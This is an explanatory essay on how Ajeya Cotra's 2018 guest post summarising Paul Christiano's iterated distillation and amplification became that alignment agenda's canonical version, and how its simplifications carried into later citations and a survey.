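# When a summary of an alignment research agenda becomes its canonical version

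## What does it mean for a summary to become the canonical version?

AI alignment is the attempt to build AI systems that behave in line with human intentions and values. This definition follows a survey of the field, *AI Alignment* (2023), and leaves open whose intentions count and which systems it covers. In *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) found three meanings of the term in the machine-learning literature. Some researchers call a system aligned when it reliably does the task its user set. Others call it aligned when its use does not create or worsen harmful trends in society. A third group, which introduced the phrase around 2016, worried that a future system more capable than people might pursue its own goals and escape human control. This group included Paul Christiano, who later founded the Alignment Research Center.

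A research agenda is one researcher's or group's connected set of problems, proposals and assumptions about how to make AI systems safe. A full entry in Arb Research's yearly catalogue, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), lists an agenda's theory of change (how the work would prevent harm), general approach, target problems, researchers, funders, critics, and the year's papers and posts. Journals publish an agenda's results, but the rest consists of plans, bets and opinions, which a researcher can revise over a weekend without announcing the change.

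According to the 2023 survey, a shared goal unites alignment research, but the field has no shared method. So learning one agenda teaches a newcomer rather little about how to read the next one, and they need somebody to introduce it.

### Where the agendas are

Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, tried to collect what the field had written. They counted 707 papers on the preprint server arXiv and 2,138 posts on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site with a small, vetted membership. They also found 1,326 items on blogs and personal websites, 582 wiki entries, 494 transcripts of talks and interviews, and 420 article summaries from a single newsletter. They list semi-public notes and instant messages among the field's usual channels too, but a public dataset can include little of that material. Theoretical work tended to go to the forum and applied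 work to arXiv, so an agenda's assumptions and overall plan are more likely to be on the forum.

Even one author's work can span separate topics. Kirchner and colleagues used an algorithm to sort the texts into five groups by the similarity of their titles and abstracts. Christiano, one of six people with more than 60 articles, was among the leading authors in two groups, with 29 texts in the group on human values and 13 in the group on systems, such as language models, that turn an input into an output.

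The usual reason for this is speed. The forum's FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, calls the field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that its researchers have not settled on common concepts and methods, and favours immediate publication and readers' ratings over journals. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, complained in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that even the fastest conferences take about three months. The article also repeats three reasons that David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, had heard from researchers outside academia: the people they want to talk to already work with them, they do not know how to write machine-learning papers, and they are too busy.

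Some work also lacks a suitable formal venue. *An alignment journal coming soon* (MacKinlay and Riedel, 2026) justifies the planned journal on the grounds that some foundational work deserves a stricter check than a blog post gets but doesn't suit a machine-learning conference, for instance because it improves no benchmark score. One full-time researcher, commenting under the post *Publish or perish*, had written no peer-reviewed alignment papers in two years and planned none, calling the decision "not even a close call".

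Large companies don't always have a single statement of their agenda either. Arb Research listed one paper under "public alignment agenda" for Google DeepMind and four documents for Anthropic, one of them labelled "an old vague view". For OpenAI it listed none, only the personal views of one employee. The catalogue's 2023 predecessor, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, complained that the field had no common knowledge of what everyone was doing, what they had abandoned and what they had only renamed. Many agendas therefore have no single original, but several texts that the author wrote over several years for different readers, and these may be inconsistent.

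### The call for distillers

In *Research Debt*, Chris Olah and Shan Carter (2017) named the problem with leaving ideas in that state. They were writing about research in general, with mathematics as their first example. They described research debt as an accumulation of missing "interpretive labor", the work of getting an idea across to other people. The LessWrong entry *Distillation and pedagogy* quotes their list of its four forms: poor exposition, undigested ideas, bad abstractions and notation, and noise, meaning more papers than anyone can filter.

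The essay's central argument compares the effort of explaining ideas with the effort of understanding them. If N researchers each explain their own ideas once and read the other N − 1, the effort per person grows like a + bN, where a is the effort of explaining and b is the effort of understanding each explanation. Only the second term grows with the size of the group. If 50 researchers each spend ten extra hours on writing, and this saves every reader one hour per write-up, the group spends 500 hours to save 2,450. Where b stays high, people cope by reading more narrowly, and the field fragments.

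Olah and Carter argue that explaining an idea well often means transforming it with better abstractions, notation and pictures, which can take as much effort and understanding as the discovery did. They concluded that researchers could not hand this work to less skilled non-experts. They thought plenty of people wanted to do it but found no career path in it and got no credit for it as research. The LessWrong entry's own definition mentions only taking a complex subject and making it easier to understand. That is accurate, but it gives a reader who stops there little hint that an explanation can change the idea.

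John Wentworth, another of the six most prolific authors in Kirchner and colleagues' data, made a similar complaint about alignment in April 2022. In *Call For Distillers*, Wentworth (2022) wrote that many technical researchers in the field are "bad-to-mediocre at writing up their ideas" in a form that others can follow, and that those who write decently spend a lot of time on it. His example was one of his own posts, which came out about two months after he had the rough mathematics and which he still did not think explained the result especially well. He did not mention Olah and Carter, but a reader pointed to their work in a comment on a copy of the post on another forum.

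A distiller is someone who condenses and explains another researcher's work. Wentworth sketched two versions of the job. An independent distiller works from what others have published, as Rob Miles does in his explanatory videos on YouTube. An adjunct distiller works beside a researcher or a small team and writes up what they are thinking, as Mark Xu had done with Christiano and with Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher. Wentworth wanted independent distillers to explain the motivation, come up with new examples and boil an argument down to its "key intuitive story". All of these can be additions. A new example is by definition absent from the original, and it may well be the thing readers remember. (Olah, Carter and Wentworth call the product a distillation. In AI that word also has a technical sense, training a faster model from a slower system, and Christiano's agenda uses it that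 way, so "summary" is the safer word for the text.)

When good summaries are scarce, any good one has little competition. There was demand from both forum readers and academics, but the supply was more doubtful. A commenter under *My understanding of what everyone in technical alignment* described forum readers who want synopses of academic papers and academics who want the forum's work in journals, with neither group keen to read up on the other. Within months of Wentworth's post there were summary-writing contests, and *Announcing the Distillation for Alignment Practicum (DAP)* presented a six-week course set up by two organisers. One reader of Wentworth's original call later found some of the results great and many "kinda meh", since most of the people writing summaries were beginners writing to learn. In a comment under *How to get people to produce more great exposition*, Wentworth agreed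 that his call had not addressed the main bottleneck.

### Five signs of a canonical version

The canonical version of an agenda is the text that people in practice name, cite, teach and criticise as the agenda. No committee appoints it, and its writer may never have wanted the job. A summary that has taken this position leaves traces that anybody can look for:

1. People call the agenda by a name that comes from the summary.
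2. Later writers cite the summary, or paraphrase it, where they introduce the agenda.
3. Teachers assign it in courses.
4. Critics argue with it as the agenda's position.
5. The agenda's own author sends people to it.

The best-documented case is Ajeya Cotra's 2018 summary of Christiano's iterated amplification. Christiano proposed repeatedly training an AI on the decisions a human makes with help from copies of that AI.

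One sign alone proves little. A course may assign the summary one week and the original texts the next, and a name can spread by word of mouth among people who have read neither. Criticism probably deserves more weight, because critics have every reason to describe the agenda accurately, and a critic who works from the summary presumably takes it to be the agenda. Unlike the other signs, a referral from the author also gives readers the author's assurance that they need not read further.

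A summary can be partly canonical, or canonical only for some audiences. Specialists may keep working from the original texts and from conversation while students, funders and outside critics know only the summary. A summary can show all five signs whether it is excellent or wrong.

### Replacement in the reference list and replacement in content

A summary can replace the original in a reference list when a writer refers to the agenda but cites the summary. Anyone can count such cases. The main loss is credit for the original, because a reader who follows the reference finds the text the writer used.

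A summary can also replace the original in content, when a writer cites the original but describes the summary. The citation names the agenda's author, but the example, the order of the steps and the simplifications come from the distiller. This does not show up in citation counts, where it looks like good practice because the right person gets the credit. A reader who follows the citation finds a text that does not quite match the description, and may well conclude that they misread it.

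Showing that a summary has become the canonical version takes care, because where the summary is accurate, a paper based on it will look much like one based on the original. The evidence has to come from places where the summary and the original differ, such as an example the distiller invented, a turn of phrase or, best of all, a mistake. Someone then has to search all the original texts, which are scattered, to confirm that the feature doesn't appear in them.

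Even if a search finds no earlier written source for a point, the distiller may have heard it from the author in conversation. Olah and Carter remark that some people hold a much more developed version of an idea than anyone has shared in public, and an adjunct distiller's job is to write such versions down. The resulting summary is partly a first publication, and on the points it publishes first, there is no earlier text for it to displace.

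### When replacement does good, and when it does harm

It is good for a summary to replace its source when the summary is accurate and clearer. Physics students learn relativity from textbooks and seldom from Einstein's papers, and this doesn't seem to have harmed physics. In alignment, it is often easy to be clearer than the source. Chi Nguyen (2020), in *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*, warned that Christiano's own posts "can be quite difficult to understand" and called Cotra's summary easy to understand, though limited in scope and short on detail. If every newcomer had to start from the original texts, each would have to put in the full effort of understanding them (Olah and Carter's b), and some would give up.

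A summary of a research agenda is harder to keep accurate than a physics textbook. If a textbook gets relativity wrong, people will find the mistake when they work through problem sets or, eventually, run experiments. An agenda consists of someone's problems, bets and assumptions, so a summary of it can be checked only by asking that person or reading what they wrote. Once readers stop doing either, they can no longer tell whether the summary is accurate.

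Replacing the original with a summary does harm when the two differ on a point that affects someone's decision, such as whether to join, fund or dismiss the work, and nothing prompts the reader to look further. A wrong date hardly matters, but a summary that misstates what the AI learns from, or which assumption the safety argument depends on, can lead a student to work on the wrong problem or a critic to refute a position that nobody holds.

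This can happen even when the distiller made no mistake, because authors change their minds after a summary is written. Original texts become outdated in the same way. The Alignment Forum's FAQ recommended Christiano's own series on iterated amplification as one of four introductions to the field, and a reader pointed out in a comment that Christiano's work had by then gone far beyond it.

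## How did a guest post come to stand for Paul Christiano's agenda?

On 4 March 2018, Christiano's blog published a guest post by Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. The post summarised, in under 2,000 words, an idea that Christiano had been developing on the blog since at least 2016. Cotra called the idea Iterated Distillation and Amplification, or IDA.

### IDA as Cotra explained it

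Cotra began with a trade-off between alignment and capability. Suppose a developer wants to train a learner, A, to be a good personal assistant, and that A could become far better at this than any human if somebody could specify exactly what a good assistant does. In practice nobody can. The developer could use broad reinforcement learning, in which people occasionally report how satisfied they are with the results and A learns to maximise the sum of those reports. Or the developer could use broad inverse reinforcement learning, in which A tries to infer people's deep, long-term values from how they act. Either way, A may discover strategies that no human would have thought of, but it is optimising a stand-in for what people want. Cotra warned that optimising even an almost correct stand-in could be disastrous.

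Narrow techniques are at the other end of Cotra's spectrum. A can imitate an expert, infer only the expert's near-term aims, or receive frequent feedback on how reasonable each action looks. These techniques keep A close to known human behaviour, which lowers the risk of misalignment without removing it. They also stop A from becoming much better than the humans it learns from.

Whether a technique counts as narrow or broad depends partly on how far ahead its rewards reach. One reader of the post asked whether an AI that people reward for reasonable actions would create situations in which some action looks especially reasonable, like a villain who stages a public threat to be seen defeating it. A reply suggested rewarding each step by how much better the new state seems to a human, V(s₁) − V(s₀). But when these differences are added up over many steps, the middle terms cancel and leave the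 value of the last state minus the value of the first, so A is again maximising how good the outcome looks. The eventual answer was that this is acceptable over short periods.

IDA is meant to escape the trade-off. If people can only align agents that copy human behaviour, how could they build one that is aligned and also much more capable than the best humans? Cotra's model for an answer was AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program. In Cotra's slightly simplified description, the program has a network p that suggests moves. To choose a move, it amplifies p by running a compute-heavy search through possible continuations, guided by p, which finds better moves than p would have picked alone. The program then distils the search back into p by training p to predict the search's choices directly. A better p makes the next search better, and the cycle continues until searching no longer changes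 p's suggestions.

IDA applies the same cycle to tasks with no board and no score. A human overseer, H, takes the place of the fixed search procedure. Cotra's example runs as follows:

1. H trains a first model, A[0], for instance by imitation, until it writes emails and schedules meetings roughly as H would. Cotra noted that this assumes a much more powerful form of imitation learning than existed at the time.
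2. H now does the job with many copies of A[0]. One copy finds a time for the client's team meeting, another decides what to order for lunch and another balances the client's budget. No copy is cleverer than H, but the copies are fast, and H combines their answers into better decisions than H could make alone. Cotra wrote this combined system as Amplify(H, A[0]).
3. The combined system is slow and costly, so the developer trains a new model, A[1], to reproduce its decisions quickly, again with narrow techniques.
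4. H works with copies of A[1], the developer trains A[2] on the result, and so on.

The pseudocode in the post reduces this to a loop that starts with a randomly initialised A and repeatedly replaces it with Distill(Amplify(H, A)). On the first pass, a random A can't help H, so the new model effectively learns from H alone, which is roughly how A[0] is produced in the example.

The safety argument works like a proof by induction. If A[0] behaves as H would, then H with many copies of A[0] should still pursue H's aims. If narrow training adds nothing new, A[1] should pursue them too. But both steps must hold in every round, because any departure from H's aims in one round carries over into the overseer for the next.

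Another reader worked out what happens when each new model only imitates the amplified system before it. If A[0] is a rock and each amplified system consists of one human and two copies of the current model, then A[1] imitates one human, A[2] imitates three, and A[n] imitates a group of 2ⁿ − 1 humans. The reader thought this design was safe, but thought it unsafe to have the new model maximise rewards given by the amplified system, and asked for separate names for the two designs. Cotra's scheme covers both because it leaves open how Amplify and Distill work.

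Cotra listed three properties that seemed necessary, though probably not sufficient, for IDA to work. First, the distill step must reliably preserve alignment, meaning that the fast model behaves as its overseer would have and loses nothing important that the overseer values. Second, the amplify step must also preserve alignment. Third, at least some humans must be above a threshold of general ability, so that with enough time, memory and assistants of similar intelligence they could solve any problem that an arbitrarily intelligent system could solve. Ought, a non-profit, was gathering evidence on the second and third. Christiano also wanted the finished model to need about as much compute to run as one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. Cotra thought this was reasonable to expect, since the end product is just another trained model, but hadn't explored whether training it would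 take too much compute.

### What Christiano had already written

Most of these ideas were already on Christiano's blog, under several names. *Capability amplification*, posted on LessWrong in 2019, is a copy of an essay from October 2016. In it Christiano defines amplification as using a weak policy A to build a better policy A⁺, usually by calling A many times. A policy is a rule that turns inputs into outputs. Suppose A cannot answer whether salt or sugar dissolves better in water. A person can still work out the answer with A's help, by asking it how to measure solubility, then how much salt dissolves in a litre (360 grams), then how much sugar (2 kilograms), and concluding that sugar is about six times as soluble.

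Christiano had two reasons for thinking the problem easier than alignment in general. First, the amplified policy could be extremely inefficient, so the person might take a day to improve on a policy that runs in a second. Second, the person starts from a policy only slightly weaker than the one they need.

Christiano measured success by what he called reachability. One policy is reachable from another if a chain of policies connects them in which each is no better than the amplified version of the one before. Ideally, every policy that a developer could run efficiently would be reachable from the trivial policy, which outputs nothing. An obstruction divides the policies into a lower and an upper group such that no amount of amplification can turn a policy in the lower group into one in the upper group.

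Christiano illustrated a possible obstruction with a thought experiment. Many copies of a person who has never seen calculus must write a very good textbook on general relativity, and each copy exists for only one day. A single copy might not be able to learn the theory in that time. The understanding would then have to be spread across many copies, none of which understands the theory, and together they would still have to write correct sentences. Christiano thought this sounded hard. The example casts doubt on the third of Cotra's conditions, which the summary presents as an assumption about human experts, with no example of how it might fail.

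The 2016 essay also contains the outer loop, in which Christiano starts with the trivial policy, amplifies it, uses the result to define a reward function, trains a better agent on that reward, and repeats. He called this very informal. He also judged capability amplification less tractable than his other research problems and probably a poor direction for machine-learning researchers. A reader who later found the essay in a series built around amplification was "very surprised" by that conclusion and asked for an explanation.

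The comparison with AlphaGo Zero is also Christiano's. He made it in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* on 19 October 2017, more than four months before Cotra's post. He described how the program trains p to predict the outcome of the search while p "chases this moving target", and then described the same loop with a general policy in place of p. He also explained that the search itself would not work as the amplifier outside Go, because a search that pursues a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment, whereas letting a roughly aligned policy think for longer might.

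A newcomer in early 2018 had many terms to sort out. Christiano called this version "iterated capability amplification", having dropped his earlier terms "bootstrapping" and "policy amplification" as too broad. He had also made an earlier proposal, ALBA, which *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda* treats as the particular scheme to discuss within the wider agenda.

Cotra supplied a motivation that needs no background, one name, one familiar example (a personal assistant) followed from start to finish, and a short list of what has to be true. Neither of these two essays by Christiano uses that example. The 2016 essay spends much of its length on definitions and open problems, and the 2017 essay assumes the reader already sees why anyone would want to amplify anything.

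### The paper of October 2018

Seven months after the guest post, Christiano and two colleagues from OpenAI published the idea in a machine-learning paper, *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018). The paper starts from the shortage of training signals. A computer can score a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph. But a person can't easily judge which of two designs for a city's transit system is better, and data on how such a system turns out take about ten years to arrive.

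In Iterated Amplification, a human expert H trains an agent X, and Amplify^H(X) stands for H working with several copies of X. Turning this into a training procedure required deciding which tasks to use, how H and the copies should work together, and how X should learn from the result. The paper uses question answering. Given a question, H asks a series of subquestions, X answers each one, and H then writes the final answer. X learns to predict the combined system's answer through supervised learning. To save H's time, a second model, H′, learns to imitate how H picks subquestions and combines answers, and H′ then produces most of the training data.

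X starts out random, so its first answers are useless. H can answer some easy questions without help, and X learns to reproduce those answers. H can then rely on X for the pieces of slightly harder questions, and the process repeats with harder questions. If everything goes well, the final X approximates an exponentially large team of copies of H, although it may reach its answers in quite different ways from H.

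The experiments covered five algorithmic tasks. In one, X is given a permutation, a fixed reshuffling of up to 64 items, and has to report where an item ends up after k reshuffles. H splits the problem in half. To find where an item lands after 40 reshuffles, H asks X where it lands after 20, and then where an item in that position lands after 20 more. H doesn't need X for two or three reshuffles, because H can look up single reshuffles directly. The other tasks were evaluating a chain of variable assignments, summing a function over all inputs that match a pattern, finding shortest paths in a graph, and tracing a point to the root of its tree.

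The experiments compared iterated amplification with ordinary supervised learning, in which the model sees the correct answers. X never saw them, apart from the basic facts that H could look up. It still learned all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown, using about twice the computation per question. Splitting a problem up is much easier to learn than solving it, so iterated amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 queries to H, depending on the task, while supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct examples.

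But Christiano and colleagues used a hand-written algorithm as H instead of a person. It split every problem correctly, so, as they pointed out, the results don't show whether humans can break down interesting real-world tasks. They had also picked problems with known solutions so that they could check the answers. The experiments do show that a model can learn from a system containing copies of itself, starting from nothing, without the errors piling up. That was worth checking because iterated amplification has no outside result to correct it, whereas a game of Go always has a winner, even when both players are bad. The experiments did not test whether either step preserves alignment.

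The way X learned was also a simplification. According to the paper, many important applications would probably instead involve learning a reward function from the amplified system and training X to maximise it, the design that Cotra's reader had thought unsafe.

The paper did not replace the guest post as the standard account, even though it has equations, experiments and Christiano's name on it. Its key assumption is that a human can coordinate several copies of X to do better than one copy, and it has no counterpart to Cotra's two conditions about preserving alignment. Readers who wanted to know why the method might produce a safe AI still had to look elsewhere, and the paper's reference list includes neither Cotra's post nor any of Christiano's blog essays.

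OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), which Christiano and Amodei wrote to announce the paper, is easier to read. It illustrates the method with the task of defending a computer network, which a person can split into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. Like the paper, it focuses on where training signals come from.

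### How the summary spread

The first recommendation came within a day. On 5 March, habryka (2018) linked to the post on LessWrong in *Explanation of Paul's AI-Alignment agenda by Ajeya Cotra*, called it very understandable and quite compelling, and asked Christiano and Cotra for permission to copy the whole text to the site. Cotra had offered a high-level outline of one training scheme, but habryka's title presented it as an explanation of Christiano's agenda.

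Critics were almost as quick to treat the post as a source for Christiano's views. On 16 March Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote up his objections to Christiano's approach, and the institute's blog published them in May. There, MIRI (2018) named "ALBA" and "Iterated Distillation and Amplification" as the texts that described the approach. So twelve days after the guest post came out, a critique to which Christiano contributed replies used it alongside his own proposal as a statement of his position.

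People who had studied the agenda closely then began recommending Cotra's summary. Alex Zhu, who wrote a FAQ on common confusions about the agenda in 2018, sent readers to it for an introduction. Late that year Jan Leike, then at DeepMind, tried to explain in a forum comment how his own proposal, recursive reward modelling, related to Christiano's. He was not entirely sure, and said that other people seemed to struggle with the agenda too. The clearest expositions he had found were Cotra's post and the October paper, but he still didn't know how they fitted into Christiano's agenda as a whole. Leike was working on a neighbouring problem and had consulted Christiano directly, so if he relied on the summary, readers with less access probably relied on it more.

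Christiano's own referral is the strongest of the five signs in this case. After hosting Cotra's post on his blog, he included it in the iterated amplification series he curated for the Alignment Forum. In his introduction to the series, *Iterated Amplification*, he calls the third part its core, and Cotra's post opens that part. He says the first four posts there describe variants of one idea, and he advises readers who find one of them clearest to concentrate on it and skim the rest. The other three are his essay *Benign model-free RL*, a piece on factored cognition (splitting reasoning into small tasks) by Andreas Stuhlmüller, and the October paper. By most accounts, nearly everyone finds Cotra's post the easiest of the four, so Christiano is in effect telling most readers that they can skim his own versions.

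Christiano did not call Cotra's version definitive. In the same introduction, he singles out *Benign model-free RL* as the general outline, into which a developer can substitute different algorithms for each component. He also says that the intuitions behind the scheme, which he covers in an earlier part, may matter more than the scheme itself. But a reader in a hurry is more likely to follow the advice about skimming than that remark.

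The series also brought the summary to beginners, because the forum FAQ recommended the series and its core began with Cotra's text. This is weaker evidence than a course that assigns the post alone, since these readers had Christiano's essays one click away.

### A name that only partly caught on

In the first sentence of the post, Cotra writes that IDA is what "I call" the scheme "here", which reads more like a label for one document than a proposal to rename a research programme. But other researchers adopted the name, and by June 2019 some were inviting collaborators to machine-learning projects on "IDA", including one on high-school mathematics problems. *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* uses Christiano's name for the scheme in its title and Cotra's abbreviation in its text.

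Christiano, though, kept saying "iterated amplification", the name used in the paper, in OpenAI's announcement and in the title of the forum series. Pace and Bird Concept use it too in *Iterated Amplification*, the Alignment Forum's reference entry on the topic. The two names have also merged. When a reader of the series asked, *Is Iterated Amplification still a current alignment paradigm that's being pursued?*, the reply, apparently from Christiano, used "iterated amplification (IDA)", in which, as a commenter complained elsewhere, the D no longer stands for anything.

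Despite the "I call", it is hard to tell how much of the vocabulary is Cotra's. Answering Leike's comment, Christiano described iterated amplification as a framework with two pieces, an amplification procedure and a distillation procedure, each feeding the other. This description nearly matches Cotra's scheme and uses both terms in Cotra's name for it. Christiano may have taken the wording from the summary, or Cotra may have taken it from him. Only the full phrase and its abbreviation point clearly to the guest post.

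### What recent papers cite

Neither of two academic papers from 2025 cites Cotra for the idea, which is thin evidence that the summary did not replace the original everywhere. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) presents a test for ways of supervising AI systems that may know more than their supervisors. It lists iterated amplification, under Christiano's name for it, among the existing proposals and cites the October 2018 paper. It does not describe how iterated amplification works, so readers cannot tell whether the researchers learned it from that paper, from Cotra or from a colleague.

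Two papers are too few to establish a pattern, but the result is unsurprising, since academics tend to be more comfortable citing a paper with experiments and three named authors than a guest post on a blog. Cotra's summary seems to be canonical for forum readers and people trying to understand the agenda, while the October paper is canonical in reference lists.

The other paper, Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), is more revealing because it explains the idea in detail. It discusses what happens when AI companies spend more computation on running their models and less on making them larger. One possibility is that a company lets a model such as GPT-4o reason at great length about each problem, which makes its answers better but more expensive. The company then trains a new model to give those better answers without the long reasoning, and repeats the process. Ord calls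 this "iterated distillation and amplification".

He explains it with AlphaGo Zero, and his figures show how far such a loop can go. The program started from a random network. After 36 hours it had overtaken the version that beat the world champion Lee Sedol, and within 72 hours it could beat that version 100 games to none. After 40 days its estimated rating was 5,185 with search, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without search, the trained network was rated 3,055, about the level of a human professional. So the fast model was still far weaker than the amplified system that had trained it.

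Ord credits the idea, in the context of AI safety, to Christiano's *Benign model-free RL*, which he dates to 2017, and says he is following Christiano in calling the training step distillation. He does not cite Cotra. This looks like a partial case of citing the original while using the summary, but the only evidence is that Ord uses the name Cotra's guest post gave the scheme. By 2025 that name was common enough that he could have picked it up elsewhere, and he may never have read the post. The AlphaGo Zero comparison isn't evidence either, because Christiano had published it before Cotra did, and Ord cites DeepMind's own paper on the program.

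Ord's purpose is also the reverse of Cotra's. Cotra presented IDA as a way to make a system capable while keeping it aligned. In her version, a human directs every round of amplification, and two of the three conditions concern preserving what that human values. In Ord's version, no human directs the amplification, and he asks whether the loop would keep raising capability or soon level off. He thinks it could amount to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves more capable, and he worries that a company could run it internally without outsiders knowing how far its models had advanced.

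## Which errors did the guest post carry, and where did they turn up later?

Mistakes are easier to trace from one text to another than names are. Three simplifications in Cotra's post caused trouble for later readers: that A[0] is nearly as capable as a human, that each distilled model behaves as its overseer would have, and that the distill step is imitation, as in AlphaGo Zero. Christiano contradicted the claim about A[0] and called the wording about behaviour sloppy, but the comparison with AlphaGo Zero was his own.

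### An objection about mind uploading

In 2018 Alex Zhu published *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, and in the comments Vladimir Slepnev asked whether the agenda needed more than its first stage. Slepnev began with mind uploading, a hypothetical technology for copying a particular person's mind into software. A trusted team of uploads, running much faster than people, could stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI and then work out what to do next. The assistants in the first stage of Christiano's plan seemed to require technology almost as advanced as uploading. A developer who had them could use them to develop uploading, and would have little use for the later rounds.

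Christiano answered that the first stage needs nothing like uploading. The developer trains a model with reinforcement learning, perhaps combined with imitation, which was already possible in 2018. Slepnev had understood that the first assistants would be as good as humans at many tasks, including answering questions about their own thoughts. Christiano replied that this was not required, and that he expected the first assistant to be better than people in some respects and worse in others, "just like existing AI".

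Slepnev then quoted Cotra's first condition, that the distill step produces a much faster model that "behaves as H would have behaved". He said this would require every distill step, including the first, to be powerful enough to upload a human, and asked whether he was looking at the wrong post. Christiano agreed that the phrase "seems wrong/sloppy". In his view, the scheme assumes only that the distill step preserves alignment, and H is a rough upper limit on the new model's intelligence. He also defended Cotra, noting that people often say an imitation learner does what the expert would do without meaning that the copy is perfect, but he admitted that the shorthand was unusually confusing here.

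Slepnev was not satisfied, because the same condition requires that the model lose no important aspect of what H values. Human values are complicated, so a model that kept all of them would have to be rather human-like anyway. Christiano replied that the model should be trying to help H get what H wants, but would represent most of H's values only as "what the operator wants", without containing them directly. A new assistant can order a good lunch for a client without sharing the client's tastes, as long as the assistant knows to ask. Slepnev said that in that case he no longer understood how the scheme worked. If every question about values goes to one living human, that human would surely be a bottleneck for any complicated plan.

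In this exchange, Christiano called Cotra's description "in that paragraph" problematic and said he "will probably correct it", but he called the descriptions in the body of the post mostly fine. The paragraph he meant covers the condition on the distill step. The statement that A[0] is nearly human-level is in the personal-assistant example, so it belongs to the part he thought mostly fine. He had just told Slepnev that the scheme doesn't require A[0] to be nearly human-level, but he did not call the statement a mistake or offer to change it.

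### The wording that stayed

Some time later, a reader of the LessWrong copy of Cotra's post cited this exchange, quoted both statements and called them misleading. As far as the reader could tell, nobody had corrected the version on Christiano's blog or the copy in the forum series, even though Christiano had published the latter after talking to Slepnev. The reader was apparently Issa Rice, who keeps Issawiki, a public wiki of notes on AI safety. In its *Stupid questions*, Rice refers to his own comment on exactly this confusion.

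Rice writes as if Christiano had promised to fix both statements, which is a little unfair to Christiano, who had offered to fix only the paragraph with the condition. But he did not fix that paragraph either. A copy of the post stored in October 2026, more than eight years after it first appeared, still has both statements word for word.

### What readers concluded from a nearly human A[0]

Cotra had flagged the assumption with the words "we assume". The assumption makes the example easy to follow, because readers know what a competent assistant does, and it gives the inductive safety argument a clear starting point.

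Christiano's own accounts start with a much weaker model. In the October 2018 paper by Christiano and colleagues, the model starts from random answers. In his FAQ, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable representation of his views, Zhu suggests starting from a question-answering system that has learned from all of Wikipedia. The developer restricts this system, for example by limiting how long it may reflect, so that it is too weak to do anything dangerous that its overseer couldn't recognise. An imagined questioner objects that such a system would "essentially still be an alien". Zhu doesn't deny this, but answers that the system only needs to avoid obvious catastrophes and be cautious about what people might object to.

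On his wiki, Rice asked why a developer couldn't stop after the first iteration and use the human-level AI. He later added that he had been mistaken about how capable the first round is, "because the writeup itself was confusing". This is direct evidence of an inherited error, since Rice himself says where his mistake came from. His mistake was also nearly the same as the conclusion Slepnev had drawn. If A[0] can already do a human's work, the later rounds look optional, and a reader may dismiss the agenda for solving a problem that its first step has made unimportant.

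Rice then wrote a corrected account, Issawiki's *My understanding of how IDA works*. A human called Hugh first rates actions directly, and the developer uses the ratings to train A₀, which is superhuman in some ways and subhuman in others. Hugh then rates actions with several copies of A₀ as assistants, which is roughly like giving him extra time to think, and the developer trains A₁ on those ratings. Much later, the models are better than Hugh at everything, including splitting up questions. Copies of the latest model then produce the ratings among themselves and only occasionally ask Hugh what he likes. Rice thought many explanations fail to emphasise this last stage, which leaves the impression that Hugh always oversees everything. That impression may also be why Slepnev worried about a bottleneck.

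The correction left Rice with a new question. If the distill step can't turn H's own examples into a model that matches H everywhere, why should it be able to do so later, with examples from an amplified system? When he asked this on LessWrong, Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, answered that a developer can improve a distilled model by collecting more examples of the same quality, or by getting better examples from an amplified system. Collecting more examples might eventually be enough, but Shah expected alternating between the two to be far more efficient. Rice asked why neither Cotra's post nor the October paper emphasised training efficiency. Shah replied that Christiano often discussed it, but that this was hard to notice because his posts were so scattered.

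To build intuition, Shah also suggested imagining that the first agent reasons perfectly but very slowly, though he immediately added that he wouldn't actually make this claim about IDA. Cotra's nearly human A[0] is the same sort of teaching device, and it does little harm as long as readers are told it is a simplification.

### "Near-human-level proficiency"

The May 2024 version of the survey *AI Alignment* drops the words "we assume" and presents the assumption as fact. Ji and colleagues introduce IDA with an initial agent, A[0], that "mirrors the decision-making of a human", and write that a "potent technique" gives this agent "near-human-level proficiency". That phrase, "potent technique", appears to be what remains of Cotra's warning that no existing form of imitation learning could do this. A reader learns that iterated amplification begins with a nearly human-level AI, and has no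 reason to suspect that the agenda's author thinks otherwise.

Ji and colleagues credit the framework to the October 2018 paper, but that paper calls its model X, starts it at random and never requires it to be nearly human before amplification begins. The symbol A[0] and the nearly human start both come from Cotra's post. Ji and colleagues' descriptions of the Distill and Amplify procedures also repeat Cotra's explanatory notes almost word for word. Their section on IDA cites the post for the distinction between broad and narrow techniques, and a footnote names it as the source of their pseudocode. But the footnote covers only the pseudocode, so a reader who wants to check "near-human-level proficiency" will follow the citation to Christiano's paper and not find it there.

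The same pages rely on Cotra's summary for much of their content, but they also contain mistakes that Cotra did not make. Ji and colleagues call A[1] the result of the amplification step, which leaves out the training that produces it. When they compare the method with AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, they describe the program's games against itself as the amplification. Christiano and Cotra use the term for the search that the program runs before each move.

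### "Behaves as H would have behaved"

Christiano's objection to this phrase applies to every round. Zhu's FAQ describes amplification as two steps forward and distillation as one step back. The new model should be stronger than the previous model but much weaker than the amplified system that trained it. Shah likewise told Rice that the distill step is there to improve speed and will in practice reduce capability somewhat.

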